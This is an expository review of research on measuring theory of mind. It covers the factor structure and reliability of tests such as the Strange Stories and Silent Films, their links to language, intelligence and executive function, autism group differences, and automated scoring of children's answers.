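Devine and Hughes introduced the Silent Films in a 2013 study, which gave them and the Strange Stories to 230 children aged 8 to 13. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers decide in advance how many latent factors lie behind the items, then compare the correlations those factors would produce with the correlations in the data. All the items from both tests loaded on a single factor, which means that children who were high on the factor tended to do better on every item. Older children had higher factor scores, even after Devine and Hughes controlled for verbal ability and family affluence.

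Devine and Hughes (2016), in *Measuring theory of mind across middle childhood*, tested 460 children aged 7 to 13 and retested them a month later. Once more, all the items loaded on one factor. The two tests correlated strongly even when the researchers controlled for verbal ability and story comprehension. Children with equal factor scores had similar chances of answering a given item correctly, whether they were boys or girls, whatever their ethnic group, and whether their families were richer or poorer.

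*Machine Learning and Deep Learning Systems for Automated Measurement* (Devine, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2023) used two much larger British samples, one of 1,135 children aged 7 to 13 and the other of 1,020 aged 8 to 13. Each child answered five questions about stories and six about film clips. The researchers compared a one-factor model with a model that had separate factors for stories and films. In the first sample, the separate factors correlated at 0.87, and the two-factor model did not fit significantly better (p = 0.07). The researchers regarded factors that correlate above 0.80 as too alike to separate, so they chose the one-factor model, which also fitted the second sample acceptably. The choice was fairly close, because factors that correlate at 0.87 share about 76 per cent of their variance, which leaves room for some skill specific to stories or to films. But when the researchers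 kept the common factor and added another for the stories, the extra factor explained nothing further.

A test can fit a one-factor model and still be imprecise. A loading is the correlation between an item and the factor, so its square is the share of the item's variation that the factor explains. In the first sample the average loading was 0.38, which means the factor explained about 14 per cent of the variation in a typical item. The weakest film question loaded at 0.18 (3 per cent) and the strongest story at 0.62 (38 per cent). The total score on all eleven questions had a reliability of only 0.57, measured by omega, which is similar to alpha but allows some items to be more closely related to the factor than others. By the formula for alpha given earlier, the researchers would need about 20 questions of the same quality to reach 0.70.

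If a test has a reliability of 0.57, a child whose true ability is average will score more than half a standard deviation above or below the average about 45 per cent of the time. This much error is tolerable in a study of a thousand children but not in an assessment of one child. Devine and colleagues report higher reliability in the 2016 sample, with internal consistency above 0.70 for the two tests together and a correlation above 0.80 between factor scores a month apart. Scores on single items were less stable, and Devine and colleagues advise researchers to use factor scores instead of totals.

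Something other than mindreading might link the eleven questions. Children who write more might pick up more points, but every question still loaded on the factor, at between 0.25 and 0.45, when Devine and colleagues took answer length into account. They also rescored the answers by whether a child mentioned any mental state at all, even a wrong one. These scores did not fit a one-factor or a two-factor model well, so a habit of talking about thoughts and feelings doesn't explain the factor. It seems to depend on children giving the right explanation. Age could also create a common factor, because older children tend to do better on everything, but it accounts for only around a tenth of the variation in this one (the coefficient was about 0.33).

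The shared format is harder to rule out as an explanation, because a child who is good at writing explanations has an advantage on both tests. Devine and colleagues describe an earlier study in which false-belief scores at age 6 predicted scores on the stories and films at age 10, even after the researchers took verbal ability and executive function into account. Children can answer most false-belief questions with a word or a gesture, so this result is hard to attribute to skill at writing explanations. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* (2024) reports that the Strange Stories also correlated at 0.34 with the triangles in the same study of 137 ten-year-olds.

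### Wider sets of tests

A 2016 study by Osterhaus, Koerber and Sodian used more kinds of test with primary school children. According to *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, the scores of 466 children in grades 2 to 4 separated into three factors: social reasoning, reasoning about ambiguity, and recognising when someone has broken a social norm. The social reasoning factor included the Strange Stories, the Eyes Test and higher-order false-belief stories (second-order stories and beyond). Children improved with age at both kinds of reasoning but not at recognising broken norms.

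These results don't contradict the work on the Silent Films. Devine and Hughes could not have found the other two factors, because neither of their tests involves ambiguous pictures or asks children to spot a social mistake. The disagreement is partly about what counts as "theory of mind".

In 2017, Hayward and Homer gave six widely used advanced tests to older children and adolescents and found no clear common ability underlying them. The Strange Stories and second-order false-belief stories, which belonged to the same factor in the 2016 work, correlated at only 0.06 in 107 children aged 7 to 13. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.25, so the true correlation could be zero or modest. Several of the tests had reliability problems. Once Hayward and Homer took account of whether children had understood the items, scores rose with age on only one test, although researchers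 use all six to study development.

In 2019, Kate Warnell and Elizabeth Redcay also found that their theory of mind measures were unrelated in preschoolers, school-aged children and adults, according to *Lab Paper Accepted!*, a notice from Warnell's laboratory. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* reports that the adults' correlations ranged from −0.115 to 0.125. It also notes that Warnell and Redcay chose their tests for variety, without a theory of which ones should be related, and did not control for language or executive function in the adults. Leaving out those controls would normally make correlations larger, so it is unlikely to explain why these were so small.

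Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim*, collected many more cases to argue against the idea that autistic people lack a theory of mind. They list studies in which the Strange Stories failed to correlate significantly with the Eyes Test, the triangles or the faux pas test. Some of these studies are too small to reliably detect a weak correlation. With 53 participants, for example, researchers would miss a true correlation of 0.25 more often than they would find it.

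Gernsbacher and Yergeau pooled 27 samples and found an average correlation of 0.089 between the Strange Stories and the Eyes Test. They point out that the confidence interval includes zero, but they used a 99.9 per cent interval, which is unusually wide. A standard 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.14. The relationship is therefore probably real, but very weak for two tests that are supposed to measure the same ability.

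### Differences within one test

Nawaz and colleagues found inconsistencies even among the Strange Stories. They tested 210 Pakistani and 46 British children, across a six-year age range, on the four most commonly used kinds of story. White lies were easier than persuasion and double bluffs, and stories of the same kind also differed in difficulty. After the researchers controlled for age and socioeconomic status, children who could explain one double bluff were not consistently better at explaining another. Factor analysis produced two factors, and the double-bluff stories were split between them, as were the misunderstanding stories.

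Some of this inconsistency is to be expected with single stories. If two stories load at 0.4 and 0.5 on the same factor, they should correlate at only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. In a sample of about 250 children, chance could easily produce an observed correlation of 0.10 or 0.30. Large differences in difficulty can also produce separate factors for easy and hard items, even if all the items depend on the same ability. The inconsistency is still a problem for anyone who wants to use one double-bluff story to find out whether a child understands double bluffs.

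### Correcting for unreliable tests

Unreliable tests make real relationships look weaker, as noted earlier, but researchers can estimate how strong a relationship would be without measurement error. Suppose each score is the sum of a true score and a random error. If the errors on two tests are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they increase the variance of each test but not the covariance between the tests. Reliability is the true variance divided by the total variance, so it follows that

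estimated true r = observed r / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Psychologists call this the correction for attenuation. If two tests correlate at 0.20 and each has a reliability of 0.60, the estimate is 0.20 / √(0.60 × 0.60) = 0.20 / 0.60, or 0.33.

The correction can make a big difference for theory-of-mind tests. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* reports reliabilities of 0.31 for a ten-item version of the Eyes Test and 0.48 for eight Strange Stories in 207 university students. Even if these two tests measured exactly the same ability, we would expect them to correlate at only √(0.31 × 0.48), or 0.39. Applying the same reliabilities to Gernsbacher and Yergeau's average correlation of 0.089 raises it to 0.23. This is a rough estimate, because the reliabilities come from different people and a short version of the Eyes Test, but it suggests that measurement error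 explains some, but probably not all, of the weakness of the relationship.

A correlation near zero remains small after correction for unreliability. If all of Warnell and Redcay's adult tests had a reliability of 0.50, their strongest positive correlation would rise from 0.125 to 0.25 and their strongest negative one would become −0.23. The correction also magnifies sampling error. If Hayward and Homer's tests also had reliabilities of 0.50, their correlation of 0.06 would become 0.12, but the confidence interval would widen to between −0.26 and 0.49. Their data would then be compatible with anything from a weak negative to a fairly strong positive relationship, and only a larger sample could narrow this range.

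The correction also doesn't remove influences that two tests share. If a large vocabulary helps children on both, vocabulary contributes to the observed correlation, and the correction enlarges that contribution too. The correction gives a better estimate of how two abilities are related in a group, but it doesn't make any individual child's score more accurate.

### Tests as steps on one scale

Low correlations are also less of a problem if the tests measure early and late steps in the same development, like the easy and hard items in the earlier example. Researchers in southern Germany looked for such a sequence by following 155 children from age four to six. They gave the children tasks ranging from simple ones about desires and false beliefs to ones about second-order false beliefs, and added a few Strange Stories from age five.

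They used the Rasch model, which places children and tasks on the same scale:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A child whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has a 50 per cent chance of passing it. At age six, the birthday puppy story had a difficulty of 1.56, and a Strange Story about a lie had a difficulty of −1.06. A child with a 50 per cent chance of passing the puppy story would therefore have a 93 per cent chance of explaining the lie.

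At each age, the tasks fitted a single scale reasonably well. Only 4 per cent of children passed a simplified second-order story at age four, while 20 per cent passed the puppy story at five and 47 per cent at six. Children also tended to keep their rank, with correlations of 0.54 between ages four and five and 0.48 between five and six. This supports the view that advanced theory of mind develops from first-order understanding. The Strange Stories again varied widely in difficulty. At age five, 81 per cent of children could explain the lie, but only 9 per cent a joke in which someone calls a big dog an elephant.

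However, the scale was not very reliable, with one estimate putting its reliability at 0.52 at age four, 0.48 at five and 0.32 at six. Correcting the correlation between ages four and five with these figures gives 0.54 / √(0.52 × 0.48) = 1.08, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. A likely reason is that the children repeated many of the same tasks each year. The formula assumes that errors in different years are unrelated. But a child's particular problem with one task, which counts as error within a single year, recurs the next year and raises the correlation between years. The relative difficulty of several tasks also changed with age, so scores at four and six do not have quite the same meaning.

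### Adolescents and adults

If theory of mind divides into separate abilities as people grow up, the divisions should be clearest in adults. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* cites work by Meinhardt-Injac and others that found two components in people aged 11 to 25: reading mental states directly from cues such as the eyes, and reasoning about them in words. On this account, the Eyes Test and the Strange Stories measure different things, although they belonged to the same factor in the 2016 study of younger children.

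The 207 students, whose average age was 19, took the Eyes Test, four triangle animations, the Strange Stories, a test of higher-order false beliefs and a four-item questionnaire about their own mindreading. Most correlations were very weak. The strongest, between the Strange Stories and the false-belief test, exceeded 0.20, the smallest value the researchers considered meaningful. The relationship remained after they controlled for vocabulary, executive function and socioeconomic status. Correcting for reliabilities of 0.48 and 0.69 raises a correlation of 0.20 to 0.35.

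An exploratory factor analysis, in which researchers use the data to decide the number of factors, grouped these two tests with the triangles. The three may share the need to explain characters' actions as part of a story. The Eyes Test and the questionnaire formed a second factor, but with opposite signs, and the researchers could not interpret it. The evidence for both factors is weak. Their eigenvalues, which measure how much each factor explains, were 1.54 and 1.03, and a factor with an eigenvalue of 1 explains no more than a single test would.

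A 2025 study by Lee and others, described by Apperly and colleagues, found a more coherent result. Young adults from varied backgrounds helped to write stories about social situations that mattered to them and decided which interpretation was correct. When 2,612 adolescents and adults answered questions about nine of these stories, all nine items loaded on one factor. Participants did better on stories by people who resembled them, but this advantage was smallest for the best mindreaders. The study shows that researchers can measure something consistently in adults, but it provides less evidence about whether different kinds of test agree, because all nine items have the same format.

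### Why the results differ

These studies differ most clearly in the tests they used. Researchers who found a single factor mostly asked people to explain or interpret behaviour in stories and films. Those who found several factors, or none, added tests such as the Eyes Test, in which people choose a word for an expression. Some of the tests whose results disagree may measure different abilities. *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations* calls this a jingle fallacy, the mistake of assuming that tests measure the same thing because they share a name.

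Scores on tests with a similar format can also correlate for reasons other than theory of mind. *Predictive context biases binocular rivalry in children and adults* reports a correlation of 0.42 between the Eyes Test and the mental-state stories in 35 children and 54 adults. But the Eyes Test also correlated at 0.35 with the control stories about physical events, which require no mindreading, so much of the first correlation may come from vocabulary, general ability or effort. The adults also scored higher than the children on the Eyes Test, and combining two age groups can raise a correlation.

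A wide age range doesn't always have this effect. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* suggests that it may instead have weakened the correlations in Hayward and Homer's study, because a test may be too hard for the youngest children and too easy for the oldest to show differences within either group. But Devine and Hughes found strong agreement over the same range of 7 to 13, so the age range alone is not a good explanation.

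How Hayward and Homer handled comprehension probably mattered more. Many children in their sample had trouble understanding the Strange Stories, so the researchers analysed only the items for which children had passed the comprehension questions. This removes differences in comprehension, which could otherwise make two story tests appear to measure the same ability. It also leaves fewer items, which lowers reliability. Both effects reduce the correlation, but only the first would mean the original agreement was misleading. The result does not show how much each contributed.

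On balance, the evidence suggests that tests in which people explain or predict what characters do, such as the Strange Stories and the Silent Films, measure a common ability. The evidence is weaker for higher-order false-belief stories and the triangles, and much weaker for the Eyes Test. To compare children on theory of mind in general, a researcher would need several test formats, enough items in each and a separate measure of comprehension.

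### Scoring open answers automatically

Such a study would produce many answers to score. The second sample of Devine and colleagues alone produced about 11,000. *What is on your mind?* (2020), by Kovatchev and others, was the first work on scoring children's open answers to mindreading tests by computer. Devine and colleagues then trained three systems on hand-scored answers from their first sample and tested them on the second, measuring the systems' agreement with human scorers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

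| System | How it works | Average agreement | Range across questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Uses features that researchers choose, such as the frequency of words, letter sequences and parts of speech | 0.57 | 0.48–0.69 |
| BiLSTM | A neural network that processes the words in both directions and learns useful features from the children's answers | 0.73 | 0.65–0.82 |
| DistilBERT | A small language model, with prior training on general text, that learns from the children's answers | 0.86 | 0.80–0.93 |

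DistilBERT came close to the agreement among trained human scorers, which ranged from 0.85 to 1.00. It did so even though the first sample wrote their answers by hand and the second typed longer ones, averaging about 15 words instead of 10.

High agreement could still hide a bias, for example if the system were stricter than people on one question and more generous on another. Devine and colleagues therefore tested whether the two sets of scores had the same factor structure, loadings and thresholds (the level of ability a child needs to earn one or two points). They found no significant differences. Human and automatic scores also gave almost the same relation between the factor and age (0.33 and 0.35) and between the factor and teachers' ratings of social competence (0.28 and 0.30).

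These results show that the system can replace the human scorers, but not that the human scores were right. The system learned one team's rules, so if that team gives too much credit for "Because Simon's a big liar", the system will too. It is also hard to tell which features of an answer determine its score. But if several laboratories used the same system, differences in marking could no longer explain differences in their results. So far the researchers have trained it only on answers in English from British children aged 7 to 13, and a researcher still has to supervise the test in the classroom.

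## Studies of what scores depend on and predict

Researchers can measure language, general reasoning and self-control separately to work out how much of a theory-of-mind score these skills account for. They can also check whether the score predicts outcomes such as how well a child gets on with classmates.

### Language

Estimates of how much scores depend on language vary widely. Gernsbacher and Yergeau cite research in which vocabulary accounted for nearly three-quarters of the variation in false-belief scores, and other research in which it accounted for even more of the variation in Strange Stories scores. In the 2025 study by Devine and colleagues, vocabulary accounted for only about 14 per cent of the variation in a common factor behind the Strange Stories, the Silent Films and the triangles (a correlation of 0.38). Differences between the samples may explain part of the gap. Devine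 and colleagues left out children who could not manage the tests without a classroom assistant. Samples that include many children with language impairments have a wider range of vocabulary, which makes correlations with vocabulary larger.

Whatever its size, the correlation is ambiguous. A child who could easily understand a double bluff may fail because the language of the story is too hard, and a good test would prevent this. But children may also learn about minds through language, by hearing people explain what others did and by learning sentences such as "she thinks it's in the basket", which embed one person's thought in another person's statement. If so, children with better language really are better at understanding minds, and a researcher who removes the effect of vocabulary also removes part of the ability the test is meant to measure.

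Gernsbacher and Yergeau report that deaf and hard-of-hearing children are more likely to fail false-belief tests. These children may have difficulty following the experimenter's questions, or they may have missed years of conversations about what people think.

The influence could also run from social understanding to language. *Is there really no Theory of Mind deficit in autism?*, a series of blog posts replying to Gernsbacher and Yergeau, points out that young children learn words partly by following other people's attention. In *At the heart of human communication*, Bambini and Lecce (2025) cite evidence that in older children pragmatic skill, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, may drive theory of mind rather than the reverse. This is a problem for the Strange Stories, whose items on sarcasm and figures of speech test pragmatics directly.

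Control stories are a better check than a vocabulary test because they require much the same comprehension as the test stories. White and colleagues gave their matched sets of stories to autistic children who had done badly on other theory-of-mind tests. These children scored lower than the comparison children on the mental-state stories but not on the stories about nature, so a general problem with stories doesn't explain their scores. However, they also scored lower on the stories about animals, which don't explicitly require reasoning about mental states. White and colleagues suggested that a difficulty with minds may affect how children understand living things more broadly. Possibly, children also explain an animal's behaviour by what it wants, in which case the animal stories are not a pure control.

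### General intelligence

Navarro (2022), in *What is theory of mind?*, compared theory of mind with two kinds of intelligence in 203 American adults. Three tests measured fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and three measured crystallized intelligence, acquired knowledge such as vocabulary. The theory-of-mind tests were the Eyes Test, the Director task and the Short Stories Questionnaire, in which people pick out remarks that could upset a character.

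All three theory-of-mind tests correlated more strongly with Raven's matrices, a fluid intelligence test about completing visual patterns, than with each other. The correlations with Raven's were 0.41 for the Eyes Test, 0.33 for the Short Stories and 0.32 for the Director task. A partial correlation estimates how strongly two tests would be related among people with the same score on a third:

partial r₁₂ = (r₁₂ − r₁₃·r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²))

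Applying this formula to Navarro's correlations, with Raven's as the third test, leaves very little:

| Pair of tests | Correlation | Among people with equal Raven's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes Test and Short Stories | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Short Stories and Director task | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Eyes Test and Director task | 0.17 | 0.04 |

Navarro also compared factor models. One had separate factors for theory of mind and the two kinds of intelligence, but it gave impossible correlations between factors (above 1) until Navarro let the Eyes Test load on fluid intelligence as well. The revised model fitted barely better than a simpler one that placed all three theory-of-mind tests under fluid intelligence. The two models scored 0.89 and 0.88 on a fit index where 0.90 is the usual minimum for acceptable fit.

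Navarro concludes that theory of mind is related to intelligence but distinct from it, and that it consists of several abilities. The factor models give little support to the first claim, but the individual tests give some. After correction for unreliability, the Eyes Test and Raven's correlate at 0.41 / √(0.72 × 0.81), or about 0.54. They share about 29 per cent of their reliable variation, so the Eyes Test is not just another intelligence test. But whatever else it measures has little to do with the other two theory-of-mind tests.

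Two features of the study probably exaggerate the role of intelligence. Navarro included the version of the Director task without a director but didn't use it to adjust the scores, so the scores still reflected differences in attention and memory. Participants also worked online for about 90 minutes, and those who stopped trying would have scored lower on everything.

Even a strong correlation would not show that intelligence produces theory of mind. Navarro, Goring and Conway (2021), in *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence*, note that most models treat general intelligence as a cause of performance on many tests. They explore a "formative" alternative, in which general intelligence is a summary of that performance rather than its cause.

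There is less evidence of this kind for children. Baglio, Blasi and colleagues (2016), in *Social Competence in Children with Borderline Intellectual Functioning*, found delayed theory of mind at every level of complexity in 28 children, aged nine and a half on average, with IQs between 70 and 85. As with language, low general ability might have slowed the development of mindreading or just made the tests harder.

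### Executive function

In the 2025 study, executive function was more strongly related to mentalizing (0.49) than vocabulary was. In *Longitudinal Relations Among Theory of Mind, Advanced Theory of Mind* (2026), Osterhaus, Sodian and colleagues investigated how this relationship changes with age. They tested 203 German children at age four, 180 of them again at five and a half, and 158 at seven and a half. At these ages, the correlations between executive function and theory of mind were 0.32, 0.23 and 0.25. Each time, executive function explained 4 or 5 per cent of the variation in theory of mind beyond what age and general cognitive ability explained.

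Osterhaus and colleagues asked whether advanced tests require a new concept or only more executive function (memory and self-control). If the tests require only more executive function, it should predict later theory of mind at every stage. However, executive function at four predicted theory of mind at seven and a half but not at five and a half, and executive function at five and a half did not predict theory of mind two years later. Osterhaus and colleagues infer that executive function helps children at the moments when they are acquiring a new concept.

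There is little evidence for this. The paper's analysis classed 88 per cent of the children as competent at five and a half, so there was little variation to predict. The paper also describes an earlier study in which executive function at six did not predict advanced theory of mind at ten. It is safer to conclude that executive function contributes modestly to scores at each age and that its role in development remains uncertain.

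### Predicting later scores

In the same German study, theory-of-mind scores at age four correlated at 0.31 with scores at five and a half and at 0.29 with scores at seven and a half, but the correlation between the two later ages was only 0.11 and not statistically significant.

Weaknesses in the tests may partly explain this result. The children took only three tests at seven and a half, and their combined score had a reliability of 0.47. Even if the scores at four were perfectly reliable, that would reduce a true correlation of 0.42 to 0.29. On the double-bluff story, children chose between two explanations instead of giving their own, so a child who guessed had a 50 per cent chance of passing. More children also passed a third-order false-belief story (76 per cent) than the second-order one (65 per cent), which was supposed to be easier. The third-order question asked them to judge two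 statements as true or false, so the format may have affected scores as much as the number of nested beliefs did.

It is also unclear how much of the prediction is specific to theory of mind. When Osterhaus and colleagues controlled for age, language and non-verbal ability at four, early theory of mind explained only another 2 per cent of the variation at seven and a half (p = 0.07). The link was statistically significant in another model that included general cognitive ability at each age. The study of children from six to ten, mentioned earlier, gives stronger evidence because the link remained after controlling for verbal ability and executive function.

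### Predicting behaviour and friendships

Gernsbacher and Yergeau list many studies in which theory-of-mind scores did not significantly predict social skills or peer relations. Several of these studies had about 100 participants or fewer, and a study of 100 children would miss a true correlation of 0.20 about half the time. But the largest study of children's everyday social skills on the list had 398 participants and would almost certainly have detected such a correlation.

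Larger studies have found links between theory of mind and behaviour. Austin, Bondü and Elsner (2020), in *Executive Function, Theory of Mind, and Conduct-Problem Symptoms in Middle Childhood*, tested 1,657 children aged 6 to 11 and asked their parents about conduct problems at the time and again roughly a year later. Children with weaker executive function had more conduct problems a year later, and theory of mind fully accounted for this link. This is consistent with weak executive function leading to conduct problems by making other people harder to understand. But the researchers measured executive function and theory of mind at the same time, so they could not establish which came first.

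#### The 2025 study of mentalizing and social adjustment

Devine and colleagues used a large sample and unusually thorough controls. Of the 1,100 children they recruited from 37 classes in British state schools, 1,020 took part. The children were aged 8 to 13, with an average age of 10.4, and 54.5 per cent were girls. Among those whose background the researchers knew, about half were white, nearly a third were Asian and 23 per cent were eligible for free school meals. The researchers registered their plan in advance and tested whole classes in two sessions about a week apart.

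The children took the Silent Films, five Strange Stories and three triangle animations, as well as tests of vocabulary, executive function and recognising emotions in faces. The average score was about half the maximum on the films and 57 per cent on the stories, so neither showed a ceiling effect.

Three measures were used to assess social adjustment. Children chose classmates for 15 roles in an imaginary play, such as someone who plays fair, and named up to three classmates they most and least liked to spend time with. Teachers rated social skills such as leadership and understanding other people's needs.

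Teachers also reported symptoms of mental health and neurodevelopmental conditions. Because children with one kind of symptom often have others, Devine and colleagues separated what all the symptoms had in common, called the P-factor, from what was specific to four groups: anxiety and depression, aggression and rule-breaking, attention and hyperactivity, and autism traits. The main results are in standard deviations and allow for vocabulary, executive function, emotion recognition, age, gender, free school meals and ethnic minority status:

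| Relationship | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| P-factor and mentalizing | −0.154 | −0.219 to −0.089 |
| Autism-specific traits and mentalizing | −0.122 | −0.229 to −0.015 |
| Attention and hyperactivity traits and mentalizing | −0.092 | −0.175 to −0.009 |
| Mentalizing and social adjustment | 0.324 | 0.149 to 0.500 |
| P-factor and social adjustment | −0.539 | −0.623 to −0.456 |
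| P-factor and social adjustment, by way of mentalizing | −0.072 | −0.116 to −0.028 |

A child one standard deviation higher in mentalizing was about a third of a standard deviation higher in social adjustment than an otherwise similar child. The same teachers had rated both social skills and symptoms, and a teacher who dislikes a child might rate that child worse on both. But the result was much the same when the researchers left out the teachers' ratings of social skills.

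The simple correlation between mentalizing and social adjustment was 0.57. By the formula for partial correlation, it would be about 0.48 among children with equal vocabulary. If vocabulary affects children's test scores but not their mentalizing, 0.48 is the better estimate, but if children develop mentalizing through language, it is too low. Either figure is good evidence of criterion validity. However, a 20-word vocabulary test may not capture the skill of following and explaining a story, which could help children both on the mentalizing tests and in the playground.

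The link between mentalizing and symptoms is weaker. Mentalizing accounted for 11.8 per cent of the relationship between the P-factor and social adjustment. This figure may be too high, because the product of the two adjusted coefficients in the table (−0.154 × 0.324) is −0.050, not −0.072. Neither autism traits nor attention problems had a statistically significant relationship with mentalizing after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. But few children in an ordinary school sample have severe symptoms, so the study could have missed specific effects. All the measures also come from a single period, so the study can't show whether poor mentalizing causes social difficulties or results from them.

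### Autism as evidence that a test is valid

Some researchers validate a test by showing that it separates groups they expect to differ in the ability. *A Systematic Review of the Current Measures of Theory of Mind*, which covers tests for adults with schizophrenia, calls this known-group validity. Theory-of-mind researchers often compare autistic and non-autistic people. *The “Reading the Mind in the Eyes” Test*, a study with about 400 autistic participants, lists false-belief tests, the faux pas test and the Eyes Test as tests on which autistic people score lower. It treats a theory-of-mind deficit as a simple explanation for autistic people's social difficulties.

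Autistic people's low scores support a test's validity only if there is independent evidence that autistic and non-autistic people differ in theory of mind. Otherwise the argument is circular, because it uses the low scores to show that the test is valid and the test's validity to show that autistic people have a deficit. *It's past time to stop using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, published in The Transmitter, argues that low scores on the adult tests are doubtful evidence of a deficit in autistic adults if it is unclear whether those tests measure theory of mind.

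#### Do the group differences replicate?

Gernsbacher and Yergeau argue that the early differences mostly disappeared when other researchers looked for them. In one 1986 experiment, children put four pictures in order to make a story. Autistic children scored 1.71 standard deviations lower than typically developing children on stories that involved a character's mental state. When four other teams repeated the experiment, the pooled difference was only 0.04 standard deviations.

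For the Strange Stories, the pooled difference fell from 1.70 standard deviations in the original studies to 0.23 in more than a dozen replications. A standard 95 per cent interval around 0.23 would run from about 0.08 to 0.38, so there is probably a small difference. Gernsbacher and Yergeau stress that their interval includes zero, but they again used a 99.9 per cent interval. If scores follow a normal distribution, a difference of 0.23 means a randomly chosen autistic person would score below a randomly chosen non-autistic person about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the original difference.

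*Is there really no Theory of Mind deficit in autism?* replies that some of these replications found differences on other tests. One team that failed to replicate the picture result found that autistic children did worse on the Strange Stories and the Eyes Test. Gernsbacher and Yergeau cite another study as a failed replication of the Strange Stories, but according to the series, its autistic participants did worse on both that test and the faux pas test. These corrections are fair, but the first doesn't rule out language as the explanation, because the Strange Stories and the Eyes Test depend heavily on words and the picture task requires no speech.

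#### Does language explain them?

Gernsbacher and Yergeau argue that people with communication difficulties will do worse on tests full of complex language. They cite comparisons in which vocabulary predicted false-belief scores better than an autism diagnosis did. Children with specific language impairment also tend to fail these tests.

The main reply is that autistic children need considerably better language than other children before they pass. On this view, they work out the answer in words, while other children reach it more directly. Gernsbacher and Yergeau find it odd that people with communication difficulties would rely on language. But according to the blog series, language may still be the best means they have. The higher threshold is hard to explain by vocabulary alone, but it doesn't show how the children who pass reach their answers.

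Tests that rely less on language give mixed results. In a film version of the Strange Stories, autistic adults scored lower, and verbal ability could not explain the difference. In another study, adults with Asperger syndrome did as well as other adults on the standard Strange Stories and Eyes Test but worse when they had to infer what someone was thinking in a filmed conversation. Yet Gernsbacher and Yergeau cite a study of covertly filmed conversations in which autistic adults inferred their partner's thoughts as well as non-autistic adults did. They also object that researchers invent subtler tests whenever the existing ones show no difference. If researchers always take equal scores to mean that the test is too easy, no result can count against the theory that autistic people have an impaired theory of mind.

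*Judging meaning*, a study of autistic and non-autistic adults, suggests that autistic people's lower scores on the triangles may come from a difference in judging meaning that is broader than theory of mind. The triangles loaded on the same factor as tests of grammar and of drawing inferences from stories. Most of the group differences were fairly small.

#### What a group difference could establish

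Another objection is that the tests agree only weakly with each other. *Is there really no Theory of Mind deficit in autism?* suggests in reply that each test measures a different aspect of the same difficulty. That could be true, but then a lower average among autistic people on the Eyes Test would provide little support for the Strange Stories, and vice versa. A difference between groups also would not show that a test ranks typically developing children correctly.

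Some researchers reject the assumption that only autistic people have trouble understanding the other group. *Beyond the Core-Deficit Hypothesis in Developmental Disorders* describes research suggesting that autistic people's apparent deficits may apply only to understanding non-autistic people. Gernsbacher and Yergeau cite evidence that non-autistic people often have as much trouble understanding autistic people. In *Theoretical limitations on mindreading measures*, Conway, Long and colleagues ask how much people's scores depend on their experience with the kinds of people they are asked to interpret, and how to score answers when nobody knows what the person being interpreted was thinking. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking both groups to interpret autistic and non-autistic people, and by asking the people being interpreted what they actually thought.

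## Systematic reviews of the tests

A single study can give an unusual result because its sample was small or its stories happened to be hard. In a systematic review, researchers decide in advance how to search for studies and which to include, so that others can check the selection. Some also carry out a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies. The reviews of theory-of-mind tests cover different ages, and a conclusion about one age group may not hold for another.

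### School-age children and adolescents

Christopher Osterhaus and Sandra Bosacki reviewed tests of advanced theory of mind beyond preschool in *Looking for the lighthouse* (2022). They found that researchers defined the ability in many ways but varied much less in how they measured it, with five tests making up more than 60 per cent of the measures used. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* draws on this review to list higher-order false-belief stories, the Eyes Test, the triangles and the Strange Stories among the most frequently used tests. Researchers therefore often give the same tests even when they disagree about what advanced theory of mind is, so a weakness in one of those tests affects a large part of the field.

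Osterhaus and Bosacki also ran meta-analyses, which linked scores to language and inhibition but not to empathy. According to *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, the average correlation was 0.376 with language (mostly vocabulary) and 0.152 with inhibition, the ability to hold back a tempting response. Scores therefore share about 14 per cent of their variation with language and about 2 per cent with inhibition. The correlation with language is almost the same as the 0.38 for vocabulary in the 2025 study by Devine and colleagues. The correlation with inhibition is far below their 0.49 for executive function, but inhibition is only one part of executive function.

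These averages are not corrected for unreliability. If theory-of-mind tests have a reliability of 0.60 and vocabulary tests one of 0.90, the correction for attenuation raises 0.376 to about 0.51. The averages also combine all tests and all ages, so an average near 0.38 could mean that every test depends on language to the same degree or, for example, that the correlation is 0.60 for stories and 0.15 for silent animations.

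*The theory of mind construct in adulthood* describes a 2023 meta-analysis by Peloquin and others in which the link between executive function and performance on second-order false-belief tests weakened with age and was no longer significant in adults. Adults may no longer need much self-control to follow the stories in these tests. But most adults pass them, so the weaker link could also be a ceiling effect.

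A related meta-analysis, *Theory of mind and text comprehension across the lifespan*, covers 47 samples with 5,123 participants aged 3 to 70, whose average age was ten and a half. The average correlation between theory of mind and understanding of written or spoken texts was 0.33, and it was similar in cross-sectional and longitudinal data. This is a concern for tests that consist of short texts, such as the Strange Stories, since their scores may partly reflect text comprehension. As with vocabulary, though, the influence could run the other way, because readers may use theory of mind to follow a story's characters.

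The lack of a link with empathy can also be interpreted in two ways. Understanding what someone feels may be separate from sharing the feeling, in which case the result supports the tests' discriminant validity. But researchers often measure empathy with self-ratings, and Yeung and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which self-ratings of cognitive empathy (working out what others think and feel) barely correlated with task performance. If the empathy scores were mostly self-ratings, the lack of a link may reflect how poorly people judge their own abilities.

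### The COSMIN standards

In *Comprehensive Assessments of Theory of Mind Abilities for School-Age Children*, Poll, Drexler and colleagues (2023) reviewed tests to help speech and language therapists find one good enough for deciding whether to work on theory of mind with a particular child. They searched four databases for research on people aged 5 to 21, and considered only assessments that covered both thoughts and emotions and appeared in at least three of the records they found. This left 27 records and nine assessments.

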